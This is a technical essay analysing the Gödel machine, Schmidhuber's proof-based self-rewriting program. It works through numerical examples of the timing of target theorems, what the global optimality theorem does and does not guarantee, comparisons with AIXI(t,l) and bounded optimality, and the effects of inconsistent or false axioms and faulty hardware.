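A rewrite that is worthwhile early in the machine's run can be harmful later. Suppose a machine runs for 10 million cycles, receives 1 unit of reward per cycle, and would find nothing better by searching further. Its *switchprog* takes 100,000 cycles, during which the machine receives no reward, and then raises the reward to 1.1 units per cycle. At cycle 2,000,500, with about 8 million cycles left, the rewrite yields about 8.69 million units instead of 8 million. At cycle 9,500,000, it yields 440,000 instead of 500,000. The rewrite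 is worthwhile only while more than 1.1 million cycles remain, so whether the target theorem is true depends on t1.

In a 2005 book chapter, Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version of the theorem, with ≥ in place of >. A machine that uses it changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse, so it can swap one program for another that is equally good. The relaxed version also allows pointless changes that the strict one rules out, such as a *switchprog* that uses only spare cycles and does nothing but immediately return control to the old software.

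### Why the theorem names a future cycle

If the theorem compared switching now with carrying on now, it would be out of date as soon as the machine had finished proving it. Recognising a target theorem and handing over control both take time, and the state changes meanwhile. The technique therefore picks a cycle t1 in the near future and proves that switching at that cycle is better. *check()* has to make the switch happen on schedule, and it does so in these steps:

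1. Test whether the last theorem in *proof* is a target theorem. If not, exit.
2. Compare t1 with the clock. If there is not enough time to set *switchbit* before cycle t1, exit.
3. Set *switchbit* to 1. No other instruction can do this.
4. Read the clock repeatedly until it has passed t1.
5. Transfer control to *switchprog*, which carries out the rewrite.

Suppose a technique completes a proof at cycle 2,000,000, the theorem has t1 = 2,000,500, and the first two steps of *check()* take 300 operations. If the searcher has the processor to itself, *check()* sets *switchbit* at about cycle 2,000,300, waits another 200 cycles, and starts *switchprog* just after cycle 2,000,500. If the policy uses every second cycle, the same 300 operations last until cycle 2,000,600. By then t1 has passed, so *check()* exits and the old software keeps running. The proof is still correct, but it is useless because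 it concerns a choice at t1.

A later t1 would have left more time. But the theorem does not count the time spent waiting, because the wait happens before t1 and is the same on both sides. A distant t1 also makes the proof harder. The proof needs enough information about s(t1) to compare the two utilities, and *state2theorem* only provides information about cycles that have passed. The technique therefore has to extend each observation to t1 by accounting for everything that happens in between, including its own remaining steps. This is easy for a part of storage that no program will write to before t1, and hard for the position of a moving robot.

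In his 2003 report, Schmidhuber suggests splitting the proof into two parts. The first is a prediction of some features of the state at t1, for example that *switchprog* will contain the bits 011010 and that *p* will still be the initial software. The second is a theorem that switching is better if the state has these features at t1. The target theorem then follows by modus ponens.

### Does a proof for every cycle avoid the deadline?

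The conditional part need not mention a particular cycle. In the example with 10 million cycles, a technique could prove that for every t from 2,000,000 to 8,900,000, if *switchprog* and *p* have the right contents at t, switching at t is better than carrying on. This theorem does not go out of date while the machine checks it, so the technique can take as long as it needs to prove it, up to cycle 8,900,000.

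A general proof still leaves a few lines to complete before a deadline, because *check()* accepts only a theorem about one named cycle, which it compares with the clock. The technique has to read the clock, add a margin to get t1, predict the relevant features of the state at t1, and substitute t1 for t. If these last lines and the check take 1,000 cycles, a margin of 1,500 is enough. If the machine misses the deadline anyway, the technique can repeat only these lines with a later t1 and keep the rest of the proof.

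The search schedule makes this more valuable. The technique in the table above used 1,000 of its 1,024 steps in phase 20. If it missed its deadline with 24 steps left, it could not repeat even the last lines. The searcher would erase its proof and restart the technique in phase 21, perhaps three million steps later. A technique with the number 2,000,500 written into its text would then produce the same useless theorem in that phase and every later one. A technique that works out t1 from the clock reading can succeed whenever the searcher starts it. Theorem 5.1 covers only the second kind, since it requires a technique to work regardless of the time.

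### What it means for the switch bit to be 0

*switchbit* has only one actual value at cycle t1, so at least one side of the target theorem describes something that does not happen. Ordinary "if" statements would express this poorly, because in logic "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. A machine that could prove its *switchbit* will be 0 could then prove "if *switchbit* is 1, the utility is a billion", or the same statement with any other figure.

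The target theorem avoids the problem by defining each alternative as an edit to the state at t1. In the 0 branch, *switchbit* is set to 0, everything else stays the same, and the machine runs forward according to the function F and the behaviour of the environment. The utility of this branch is the expected rewards from t1 to T. The 1 branch is defined in the same way, with *switchbit* set to 1. Both utilities are well defined, whatever the bit's actual value.

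A 0 at t1 can mean "keep searching" only if some instruction reads *switchbit* after t1 and acts on its value. Schmidhuber's description of *check()* does not include such an instruction. It has *check()* transfer control to *switchprog* after the wait. If the code did exactly that, changing the bit to 0 at t1 would make no difference, because *switchprog* would run in either case.

If the machine ran *switchprog* whatever the value of *switchbit*, the two utilities would be equal for any *switchprog* that ignores the bit. A machine using the strict theorem could never justify such a rewrite, while one using the relaxed theorem could justify any of them, however harmful. Even the strict test would pass a *switchprog* written to perform badly when it reads a 0. A single conditional jump after the wait would fix this by going to *switchprog* if *switchbit* is 1 and returning to the proof searcher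 if it is 0. Schmidhuber presumably intends this, since he describes the 0 branch as continuing the search for other rewrites.

Even with that jump, a difficulty remains, because editing *switchbit* does not move the instruction pointer. If *check()* is waiting at cycle t1, it will read the edited bit and both branches will work as intended. If the processor is doing something else at t1, an edited 1 has no effect, and both branches continue searching. The proof therefore has to establish that *check()* will be waiting at t1, which depends on whether the machine finishes that same proof in time. Schmidhuber points out that proof techniques may reason about the code of *check()*, but here they would also have to predict that they will find the proof in time.

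A designer could avoid this by moving the conditional jump into the software that divides the processor between the policy and the searcher. That software could read *switchbit* whenever the clock reaches a multiple of 1,000, regardless of what the machine is doing. In the example, *check()* would set the bit at cycle 2,000,300, t1 would pass at 2,000,500, and the jump to *switchprog* would follow at 2,001,000. Editing the bit to 1 at t1 would lead to *switchprog*, and editing it to 0 would lead to more searching, whether or not the machine had finished its proof.

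## The global optimality theorem: what it compares and what it leaves out

The target theorem concerns a single candidate, the program that *switchprog* contains at cycle t1. A machine that runs this program as soon as it can prove it useful seems greedy, meaning that it takes the first gain available and may miss a larger one. Schmidhuber raises this objection, asking whether the machine could end up at a local optimum, a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. He answers no, citing the global optimality theorem, which is Theorem 4.1 in the 2009 article and Theorem 2.1 in the 2003 report.

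### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Theorem 4.1 assumes that a formula can express the utility function and that the machine's formal system is consistent. If the machine proves a target theorem about a *switchprog* and therefore runs it, the self-change is "globally optimal in the following sense": starting this *switchprog* has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later. With the relaxed target theorem, the utility of starting it is at least as high, but not necessarily higher.

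The one-paragraph proof compares the machine's two options at cycle t1. The machine can run the present *switchprog*, or it can leave *switchbit* at 0 and search until it finds a better one. The second option includes every program that the searcher might still produce, and there may be infinitely many. If these programs made waiting the better choice, the machine could not have proved that switching now was better. This step assumes that whatever the machine proves is true, which is stronger than the theorem's stated condition of consistency.

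The conclusion adds little to the target theorem, since it only replaces "*switchbit* is 0" with a description of what the machine does in that case. Schmidhuber acknowledges this in his 2003 report, where he writes that the machine is optimal relative to any formal criterion the designer supplies because "it is defined this way", and that the paper needs no complex proofs because the machine has to find those itself. The substance of the global optimality theorem is therefore in what carrying on without a switch includes.

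### What carrying on is worth

Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 cycles left and earns 1 unit of reward per cycle. It has a candidate program A that would raise the reward to 1.2 units per cycle at once, but would also delete the proof searcher. If the machine carries on instead, the searcher will find a program B after 300,000 cycles, and B will raise the reward to 2 units per cycle. The table ignores the time needed for the switches and adds a version of A that leaves the searcher running:

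| Choice at t1 | Reward per cycle, first 300,000 cycles | Reward per cycle, last 700,000 cycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on and switch to B | 1 | 2 | 1,700,000 |
| Run A and delete the searcher | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1,200,000 |
| Run A, keep the searcher, switch to B | 1.2 | 2 | 1,760,000 |

A greedy method would compare 1.2 with 1 and run A in either version. In the version that deletes the searcher, the target theorem is false because carrying on yields 500,000 more units, so a machine whose axioms are true cannot prove it and keeps searching.

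B would yield 2,000,000 units if it started at once, but the 300,000 cycles of waiting reduce the value of continuing the search to 1,700,000. If the searcher needed more than 800,000 cycles to find B, continuing would yield less than 1,200,000, and the machine would do better to give up the search and run A.

If A keeps the searcher, the machine can run A now and switch to B later, so A's target theorem is true. Some descriptions of the theorem are therefore too strong. In the abstract of the 2009 article, Schmidhuber writes that the proof must have demonstrated "the uselessness of continuing the proof search" for better rewrites. But here the machine runs A, continues the search, and gains another 560,000 units from it. It has proved only that continuing without A is worse. The *Gödel machine* entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong adds the condition that no other rewrite "can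 be proved to be more useful in a reasonable amount of time". B might well be such a rewrite, and the machine is still right to run A.

When the outcome of the search is uncertain, the value of continuing is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the search has a one in ten chance of leading to a rewrite worth 550 units, and otherwise leaves the machine with 50, continuing is worth 100 units. A rewrite worth 101 therefore passes the test, even though continuing might have led to one worth 550. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which transfers the theorem to another design for self-improving programs, restates it as a comparison with letting the searcher continue and produce "any alternative switchprog later". That comparison holds for the search as a whole but not for every program it might produce.

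The searcher does not have to work out the numbers in the table. Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, accepts in the blog post *Godel Machines* that the value of continuing already includes future discoveries, but writes that assuming a searcher that can compute this value "almost feels like cheating". He reasons that if a Gödel machine could achieve general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general intelligence any other way.

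Schmidhuber had pointed out that a proof only has to establish which utility is higher, without computing either. This may be manageable for the version of A that keeps the searcher. The proof has to show that A adds 0.2 units to every cycle until the next rewrite, and that A neither delays later rewrites nor makes them less valuable. It can do this without any information about B. For the version that deletes the searcher, the proof has to put an upper limit on what the searcher would have found, which makes Zhang's objection much harder to answer.

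### Local maxima and meta-levels

Schmidhuber's claim that there are "no local maxima" depends partly on the freedom to choose any program as *switchprog*. Methods that improve a program by small steps get stuck when every small step makes it worse. The Gödel machine can combine any number of changes in one *switchprog*, and its utility adds up the rewards until the end of its life. It can therefore accept a change that increases reward only in the long run, which a method that checks the reward after each step would reject. Schmidhuber's example is spending ten years without reward to build a faster computer.

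Designers of learning systems can add a program that improves the learner, then another that improves that program, and so on. Each meta-level needs its own measure of success, and the designer has to fix the top one by hand. In a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber writes, all possible meta-levels "are collapsed into one", because a proof that a rewrite is useful accounts for its effect on all later rewrites.

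Suppose a rewrite changes only the probabilities P(w) that the searcher gives to proof techniques, and as a result the machine in the table finds B after 250,000 cycles instead of 300,000. The rewrite earns no reward directly, but the machine receives 2 units per cycle instead of 1 for 50,000 more cycles, so the rewrite is worth 50,000 units. Changes to the policy, or to the code that adjusts these probabilities, can also be valued in units of reward, so the same comparison applies to all three. But the further a change is from the policy, the more of the machine's future behaviour a proof has to cover before it reaches any reward.

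### Can later rewrites do harm?

A rewrite may replace the proof searcher, and with it the rule that the machine must prove a change useful before making it. In the 2009 article, Schmidhuber asks what would then keep later self-changes from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful for all the future changes it makes possible, and calls this one of the main points of the design. He repeats the argument in Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, a lecture for a general audience.

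The reply is correct about total reward. Suppose a *switchprog* raises the reward from 1 to 1.1 units per cycle, but installs software that will ruin itself after 100,000 cycles and earn nothing for the remaining 900,000. Switching therefore has a utility of 110,000 units. Keeping the old software yields at least 1,000,000 if it keeps earning 1 unit per cycle, so the target theorem is false.

But Theorem 4.1 does not guarantee that every later change will be an improvement. Suppose the new software makes changes without proving anything about them. Each change has a 90% chance of gaining 2,000 units and a 10% chance of losing 5,000, for an average gain of 1,300. If the machine can prove these figures, and keeping its current software would bring in less, it can adopt the new software. On average, one later change in ten will then do harm. The theorem covers the decision to adopt the software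 but not the changes that follow, because the machine no longer proves target theorems about them.

The machine cannot justify switching to a utility function that assigns a billion units to every cycle by counting those units, because both sides of the target theorem use the present utility function. It may change its utility function only if the change is useful by the old one. For example, it might replace the formula with an equivalent one that makes proofs shorter. The design in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* is stricter, since it makes both the utility function and the axioms read-only.

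### A better rewrite that the machine has not found

The theorem compares running the present *switchprog* at t1 with continuing the proof search. It leaves out any better program that the machine could run at t1 but has not found.

Suppose that running A at t1 yields 101 units over the rest of the machine's life and rules out any later switch. Another program, B, would yield 150 units if it started at t1, but it loses 1 unit for every 1,000 cycles of delay. The searcher needs 50,000 cycles to find B, so by then B is worth 100 units. The target theorem for A compares 101 with the 100 units from continuing the search, not with the 150 units B would have yielded at t1, so the theorem is true and the machine runs A.

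If the searcher needed only 10,000 cycles to find B, carrying on would yield 140 units, and the machine could not justify running A. A passes the strict test only if finding B takes more than 49,000 cycles. Since A must yield more than carrying on, the loss from choosing A over an immediate switch to B is limited to less than the loss from delaying that switch. Here the loss from choosing A is 49 units, and the loss from the delay would be 50. This limit is useful when the searcher finds better programs quickly. If finding B would take most of the machine's remaining life, the machine may give up nearly everything B could have yielded.

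In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber describes the proof as implying that no other rewrite is "even better than what I have so far". This is wrong, because B is better than A. He summarizes it accurately in his 2003 report, where he writes that none of the alternatives the search could find is "worth waiting for".

The machine's choice at t1 is still sensible. It does not have B yet, and finding it would take 50,000 cycles. No other way of choosing between A and further search would do better from this state with this searcher. But a different searcher, testing the same proof techniques in another order, might have found B before A and earned 150 units. The theorem does not cover the choice of searcher, which the designer makes before the machine starts.

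Schmidhuber states this restriction himself, calling the present *switchprog* the "best of all possible relevant self-changes" only relative to the machine's limited resources and initial proof search strategy. Other writers sometimes leave the restriction out. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), for instance, summarises Gödel machines as a framework for "globally optimal self-modification under a utility function", which a reader could take to mean that the machine finds the best possible version of itself.

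### Search time already spent

Neither side of the target theorem counts the search that led to the proof.

Suppose a machine lives for 1,000,000 cycles and its policy would earn 1 unit per cycle if it had the processor to itself. The searcher uses half the cycles, so the policy earns only 0.5 units per cycle. At cycle 900,000 the machine completes a proof and switches to a program that earns 2 units per cycle. The new program earns 200,000 units over the remaining 100,000 cycles, whereas the old policy would have earned 50,000 if the searcher found nothing else. By Theorem 4.1, the rewrite is globally optimal. Over its whole life, however, the machine earns 650,000 units (450,000 before the switch and 200,000 after it), while the policy alone would have earned 1,000,000.

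The same rewrite would have made up for the search if the machine had found it before about cycle 667,000. At cycle 900,000 it is too late for that, but the rewrite is still worth making. The searcher's 450,000 cycles are a sunk cost, since they are gone whichever option the machine chooses. Counting them at t1 would be a mistake, because the machine might then refuse a rewrite that gains 150,000 units.

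The target theorem therefore correctly starts at t1, but no theorem covers the designer's earlier decision to give the searcher half the cycles. The machine can change the shares later, but only after it finds a proof that the change is useful, and searching for that proof uses some of the cycles the change is meant to save. Theorem 4.1 would also hold for a rewrite that gains 10 units after 100,000 cycles of search.

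At every target theorem, the machine weighs the likely benefits of further search against the resources it would use, then follows the schedule in its current software until the next one.

### A machine that never finds a proof

Theorem 4.1 applies only to rewrites that the machine carries out. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it never rewrites itself, and Theorem 4.1 holds trivially. It would hold even for a machine with no useful axioms.

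In that case the machine in the previous example earns 0.5 units per cycle for its whole life and ends with 500,000 units, half of what its policy could have earned alone. At the end of his 2003 report, Schmidhuber writes that the machine "will never get worse than its initial problem solving strategy". This is true if the strategy means the complete initial software, including the time it gives to the searcher, but not if it means the policy running by itself. The size of the loss depends on how busy the policy would keep the processor.

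A machine can sometimes stop a useless search by deleting its own searcher. Like any other rewrite, this needs its own target theorem. Suppose the axioms imply that no program can earn more than 1 unit per cycle, and that without the searcher the policy earns 1 unit in every remaining cycle. Keeping the searcher earns less for at least the next few cycles, and the machine can never make up the difference. The proof is short and need not predict what the searcher would do. Schmidhuber similarly expects that in tasks where the best behaviour is to repeat one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its more time-consuming software, including the searcher.

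This argument fails if the axioms allow rewards of up to 3 units per cycle. The proof then has to show that the searcher would not find a much better program soon enough, whatever techniques it tests. A search that will never succeed may continue until the end of the machine's life because the machine has no proof that the search is hopeless.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) state this limit openly in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which replaces the proof with a statistical test of each proposed change. If their assumptions hold, the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a level the user chooses. They say they do this "without guaranteeing that improvements will be found", and describe a trade-off between wrong changes, missed improvements and the resources used for testing.

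Their standard is also less demanding than Schmidhuber's in that a change has to improve on the present program, but not on everything that program might go on to find. If the test measured reward per cycle, the version of A that deletes the searcher would pass, with 1.2 units against 1. Schmidhuber's target theorem rules that version out because the machine would lose 500,000 units by switching to it.

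### Compared with AIXI(t,l) and with every other program

Schmidhuber presents the theorem as an advance on the kind of optimality that Hutter proved for AIXI(t,l), which ignores constant factors. The two guarantees differ in more than their treatment of constants:

| | AIXI(t,l) | A rewrite under Theorem 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Every program within the limits on length and time that has a short enough proof | Carrying on with the present software |
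| Measure of success | Each program's own estimate of its future reward | The designer's utility function |
| Time before the comparison starts | Does not count: about L²·2^L steps of preparation | Does not count: all search before t1 |
| Time after it starts | Does not count: each turn may take 2^l times as long as a rival's | Counts in full |

Theorem 4.1 gives the stronger guarantee on computing time after t1. A rewrite that slows the machine down by a constant factor reduces its reward and may fail the test, even though O() notation would ignore the factor. Schmidhuber also lets the designer choose from a wider range of goals, such as the best reward in the worst case or the highest reward per unit of time, without adopting Hutter's assumptions about the environment.

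Hutter's guarantee covers a wider range of rivals, including programs that nobody has thought of. He also showed that programs with the required proofs exist, and that with large enough limits they come as close as one likes to the value AIXI would achieve on a given turn. Theorem 4.1, by contrast, does not guarantee that there is a target theorem to prove, or that a machine's first rewrite will be good by any standard other than the machine's own prospects at the time.

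The guarantees for AIXI(t,l) and the Gödel machine both leave out the search that comes first, but the omission matters much more for AIXI(t,l), which does nothing during its enormously long preparation. The Gödel machine's policy acts from the first cycle, so the machine loses only the reward the policy could have earned with the searcher's share of the time.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more demanding standard in 1995. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same computer in the same class of environments. This standard covers the program's whole life and counts the time it spends thinking. The machine that searches in vain for 1,000,000 cycles satisfies Theorem 4.1 throughout, but it is not bounded-optimal, because its policy running alone would earn twice as much.

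Russell and Subramanian also define a looser version for cases where nobody can find the best program. A program meets it if, on a computer faster by some constant factor, its worst-case performance would be as good as any other program's on the original computer. They show that for ordinary computing problems this is the same as optimality in O() notation. On a computer twice as fast, the machine with the fruitless search would match its policy running alone on the original computer. That does not make it optimal even in the looser sense, because some other program might be far better than the policy.

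Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is for a designer who has only a mediocre program and wants it to improve while it is running. A designer who already had the bounded-optimal program would not need one. For this purpose, a rule about when to accept a rewrite is more practical than a comparison with every possible program. But the rule does not make the result bounded-optimal, and it does not extend what the computer can do in principle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explicitly distinguishes proving that a program has improved by some measure of utility from proving that it can solve problems beyond the reach of its available resources.

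## What the axioms must get right: consistency, truth and faulty hardware

A target theorem must be true to help the machine, but Schmidhuber requires only that the machine's formal system be consistent. The example of the counter that jams at 2 shows that a consistent system can prove false statements about hardware. Whether consistency is enough for Theorem 4.1 depends on what the target theorem is about.

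### When consistency is enough

Suppose the lifetime T is known, the machine and its environment are deterministic, and a program could calculate the environment's next state. If the axioms describe all of this correctly, including the starting state, a finite calculation settles whether a target theorem is true. The calculation sets *switchbit* to 1 in the state at t1, works out each later state up to T, and adds up the rewards. It then does the same with *switchbit* at 0 and compares the totals.

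For example, let T be 100 and t1 be 98. Carrying on earns 1 unit in each of the last three cycles, or 3 in total. The *switchprog* earns nothing for two cycles and then 2 units in the last. The target theorem is false, because 2 is not greater than 3. The system can derive every state in both branches, then the two totals, and finally the negation of the target theorem, so if it is consistent it cannot also prove the theorem.

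This argument needs very little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. It has no rule of induction and cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x. But Peter Smith's textbook *An Introduction to Godel Theorems* shows that Q proves every true statement, and refutes every false one, in which all variables have an upper limit. For example, a claim about every x up to 3 amounts to four claims, about 0, 1, 2 and 3, and Q can prove or refute each of them. If we code the machine's states as numbers, a claim about its behaviour up to a known cycle T is also a statement with limited variables.

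Consistency covers every proof that the system allows, including those the machine will never find, so the machine does not have to carry out the calculation. With 100 million cycles left, a proof that goes through both branches cycle by cycle has at least 200 million lines, so the machine could not finish it in time to use it.

A designer may not be able to tell whether an axiom system is consistent. *An Introduction to Godel Theorems* gives the example of adding Goldbach's conjecture to Q as an axiom. The new system is consistent only if the conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is. A designer who added a plausible conjecture to the axioms to shorten the proof search would therefore not know whether Theorem 4.1 applies to the machine.

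An inconsistent system proves every statement. For some statement A, it proves both A and "not A". From A it can derive "A or B" for any B, and from "A or B" and "not A" it can derive B. B could be the target theorem for a *switchprog* that erases the machine's memory.

### A life without a fixed end

The argument still works if the designer doesn't know T in advance, as long as the axioms determine when the machine's life ends, for example when its fuel runs out, and the life does end in both branches. Q can also prove every true statement of the form "there is a number with this property", provided a finite calculation can check the property for any given number. "There is a cycle at which the life ends with a total of 2 units" is such a statement, so the system can prove the correct totals.

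The argument fails if the machine might run forever. Suppose a *switchprog* makes the machine do nothing but search for a contradiction in standard arithmetic, and the environment gives a reward of 1,000 if the search succeeds. The old software would earn a total reward of 10. If standard arithmetic is consistent, as mathematicians believe, the search never succeeds and switching earns nothing.

Suppose the axioms include the false statement that standard arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, standard arithmetic cannot refute this statement, so adding it does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that the search will succeed, and so that switching is better. For each cycle, it can also prove that the search has not succeeded by then, but none of these theorems contradicts the claim that it will succeed at some later cycle.

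If the same machine had a known lifetime of a trillion cycles, the reward would have to arrive within that time. The system could show by calculation that it would not, so a consistent system could not prove the target theorem.

No designer would add this axiom on purpose, but requiring consistency does not rule it out. Requiring 1-consistency, a stronger condition, would rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1-consistent system as one that proves no false statement of the "there is a number" kind.

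Consistency does guarantee the opposite kind of claim, that something never happens. *An Introduction to Godel Theorems* shows that a system containing Q is consistent exactly when it proves no false statement that every number has some checkable property. If a consistent system proves that the old software never earns more than 10 units, that is true, but if it proves that the new software will eventually earn 1,000, that may be false. The same applies to the machine that has to settle Goldbach's conjecture. A proof of the conjecture in a consistent system shows that it is true, but a proof that some even number breaks it, without naming the number, does not show that it is false.

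### An environment distribution known only to lie in a set

A random environment with known probabilities makes little difference if T is known. Each utility is then an average over a finite number of possible histories. A program may be unable to compute this average exactly, but it can approximate it to any accuracy. If switching is worse, a close enough approximation will show this, and a target theorem would contradict the result. If the two averages are equal, no approximation can rule out a small difference, and a consistent system might still prove that switching is better. The machine would then switch without gaining or losing expected utility.

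If the designer supplies only the set M, a proof can assume nothing about the true distribution μ except that it belongs to M. The same proof would work for any other member of M, so the target theorem has to hold for all of them, as the example theorem about the six-bit pattern does.

Suppose M contains two distributions, μ1 and μ2, and two candidate programs have these utilities:

| Choice at t1 | Utility under μ1 | Utility under μ2 |
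|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 60 |
| Run A | 110 | 65 |
| Run B | 190 | 55 |

The machine can justify running A, which is better under both distributions. It cannot justify B, which would gain 90 units under μ1 but lose 5 under μ2. This holds even if the designer thinks μ2 very unlikely, because a set of distributions does not include their probabilities.

A large set M makes proofs much harder. If M contains every computable distribution, as Schmidhuber allows, one of its members describes an environment that gives no reward after t1. If all reward comes from the environment, both utilities are 0, and the strict target theorem is false for every *switchprog*. Observation cannot rule out such environments, because some computable environment matches everything the machine has seen so far and then stops giving reward.

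The relaxed target theorem has a similar problem. Another computable environment gives 1 unit of reward per cycle as long as the machine's outputs match those the old software would have produced, and none after the first difference. Any rewrite that changes an output before the last cycle loses reward in this environment.

The designer can avoid this by choosing a narrower set of distributions or by giving each one a weight, as Hutter did for AIXI. The weighted average is a single distribution, so the target theorem has to hold only for that one. If the distributions in the table have equal weights, B is worth 122.5 units and carrying on is worth 80, so the machine can justify B. Schmidhuber's example of the robot looking for gasoline uses a single distribution of this kind, the Speed Prior.

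If the true distribution is not in M, the environment axioms are false, though they may be consistent. Under a third distribution, A might earn 40 units and carrying on might earn 100. The proof that A is better would be valid, but the machine would earn 60 units less by relying on it.

Schmidhuber also considers environments that no program can compute. He points out that proofs about them are still finite strings of symbols, like the finite proofs physicists write about the real numbers. This is a good reason to think the machine can find useful proofs about them. But no calculation can show that a theorem about such an environment is false, so the machine depends entirely on the truth of its environment axioms.

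### A false timing axiom

A false hardware axiom can mislead the machine even when T is known and nothing is random. Suppose a machine with a life of 100,000,000 cycles earns 1 unit per cycle. According to its axioms, copying a block of storage takes 1 cycle, but it actually takes 1,000. Early in its life, the machine considers a rewrite that makes 1,000,000 copies, earns nothing while copying, and then earns 1.1 units per cycle.

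According to the axioms, the copying takes 1,000,000 cycles. The rewrite then earns 1.1 units in each of the remaining 99,000,000 cycles, or 108.9 million in total, compared with 100 million for carrying on. The machine proves the target theorem and starts copying. But the copying actually needs 1,000,000,000 cycles, ten times the machine's life, so when that life ends the machine has made a tenth of the copies and earned nothing from the rewrite.

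The axioms are consistent because they are true of a possible computer that copies a block in a single cycle. The finite calculation does not help, since the system would do it for that computer instead of the actual one.

Axioms that overstate how long an instruction takes also do harm. If they list a copy instruction as taking 1,000 cycles when it takes 1, the machine may reject useful rewrites or replace the instruction with a routine that takes 500 cycles.

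The machine could discover the error by timing a copy with *state2theorem*. If storing a clock reading takes one cycle, the axioms imply that the readings before and after the copy differ by 2. The observed readings differ by 1,001, so the proof contains a contradiction.

If an observation added by *state2theorem* contradicts the axioms, the machine can prove a target theorem for any *switchprog*, including one that deletes the policy. None of the six proof instructions tests for contradictions, and *check()* examines only the last theorem and the clock. BIOPS tries short proof techniques early, and one that times a copy and exploits the contradiction may be shorter than one that proves a real improvement. The formal system in Theorem 4.1 must therefore remain consistent together with every observation that *state2theorem* may add.

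The machine also can't simply correct the axiom. In the 2009 article, Schmidhuber allows it to change its axioms only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. Under the old axioms, a copy takes 1 cycle, so replacing that figure with 1,000 would introduce an error. Once the machine has found the contradiction, it can prove that the correction is useful, but it can prove the same of any other change.

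### Hardware that makes mistakes

Even carefully measured hardware axioms are false if the hardware ever fails. The axiom for the instruction pointer, for example, covers every cycle between the first and the last. If each cycle has a one in 10^15 chance of going wrong, a machine running at a billion cycles a second has about a 63% chance of at least one error in its first 10^15 cycles. It completes them in under twelve days.

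Schmidhuber briefly discusses probabilistic hardware, for which the function F would give a probability for each possible next state instead of a single next state. The expected value in the utility formula would then average over hardware errors as well as the environment's behaviour. He thinks this may be the most realistic approach, since all physical hardware makes errors.

The target theorem then compares two averages. The theorem can still be certain, just as it is certain that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. If T and the error probabilities are known, the averages cover a finite number of histories and the argument from consistency works as before, though the error probabilities still have to be correct.

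But the machine also derives its proofs on this hardware. Schmidhuber writes that the proof-verification mechanism must allow for the fact that "there is no such thing as a certain theorem", and that statements are at best true with some probability.

If each proof step has a one in 10^12 chance of going wrong, a proof of a billion steps has about a 0.1% chance of containing an error, and a proof of 10^12 steps has about a 63% chance. On faulty hardware, *apply-rule* may add a line that does not follow, so a separate proof checker becomes useful, though the original design does not have one. If the proof technique has used *delete-theorem* to remove earlier lines, the machine has to run the technique again to recover them. This takes time, so t1 has to be later.

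The machine also needs a rule for acting on a theorem that is only probably true. Suppose a target theorem has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and the rewrite gains 1,000 units if it is correct but loses 10,000,000 if it is not. Switching would then lose about 9,000 units on average, even though the theorem is almost certainly true. Schmidhuber does not say what rule *check()* should follow in such cases.

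Theorem 4.1 therefore gives a weaker guarantee. A rewrite is globally optimal in the theorem's sense only if the derivation was carried out correctly, and the machine can only estimate how likely that is. The theorem also does not cover rewrites that start by accident, for example when a faulty jump sends the processor to *switchprog* without any proof.

### Does probability remove the problem of consistency?

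Schmidhuber adds that probabilistic settings automatically avoid some consistency problems. If the machine has proved only that an event is likely, observing a different outcome does not necessarily contradict the proof.

This is correct, but it does not make the axioms true. Suppose the copying axiom now states that each copy independently takes 1 cycle with probability 0.999 and 1,000 cycles otherwise. On the actual hardware, every copy still takes 1,000 cycles. Even a hundred slow copies in a row do not contradict the axiom, although they have a probability of only 10^(−300) under it. The system stays consistent, so the machine cannot prove every statement. But it still proves that a million copies take about 2,000,000 cycles on average, and it still copies for the rest of its lifetime.

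To learn from slow copies, the machine needs axioms that treat the copying time as unknown. For example, they could assign probability 0.999 to every copy taking 1 cycle and 0.001 to every copy taking 1,000. After a single slow copy, the machine can infer that all copies are slow, and it can no longer justify the rewrite.

With these axioms, starting the rewrite without a test is worth about 108.8 million units on average. A version that times one copy first, and continues only if it is fast, is worth about 100,000 units more because it avoids the one in a thousand chance of losing everything. If the searcher would find this safer version within about a million cycles, waiting for it is better, so the target theorem for the untested rewrite is false.

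This works only if the designer's list of possible copying times includes the true one. If the axioms allow only 1 cycle or 10, a copy that takes 1,000 contradicts them, and the machine can again prove any target theorem.

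## From 2010: whether a useful rewrite can ever be proved

A Gödel machine with true axioms still needs a target theorem that it can prove, and Theorem 4.1 does not guarantee that such a theorem exists. Schmidhuber gave examples of tasks where the proof is easy and others where it is impossible. From 2010, critics asked whether the machine would ever rewrite itself outside the easy cases, and researchers connected the problem to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

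### Limits that Schmidhuber accepted

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber concludes that even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing resources must ignore self-improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove. A realistic machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs need more time or storage than it has. He adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem.

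A Gödel machine may be unable to prove that accepting a good offer is worthwhile. Suppose the machine might live forever and earns nothing at present. The environment offers it 10 units now, but will take away 1,000 if a search for a contradiction in the machine's axioms ever succeeds. If the axioms are consistent, accepting gains 10 units. To prove this, the machine would have to prove its own axioms consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If the machine's lifetime is known, a cycle-by-cycle proof exists, but the machine could not finish it in time to use it.

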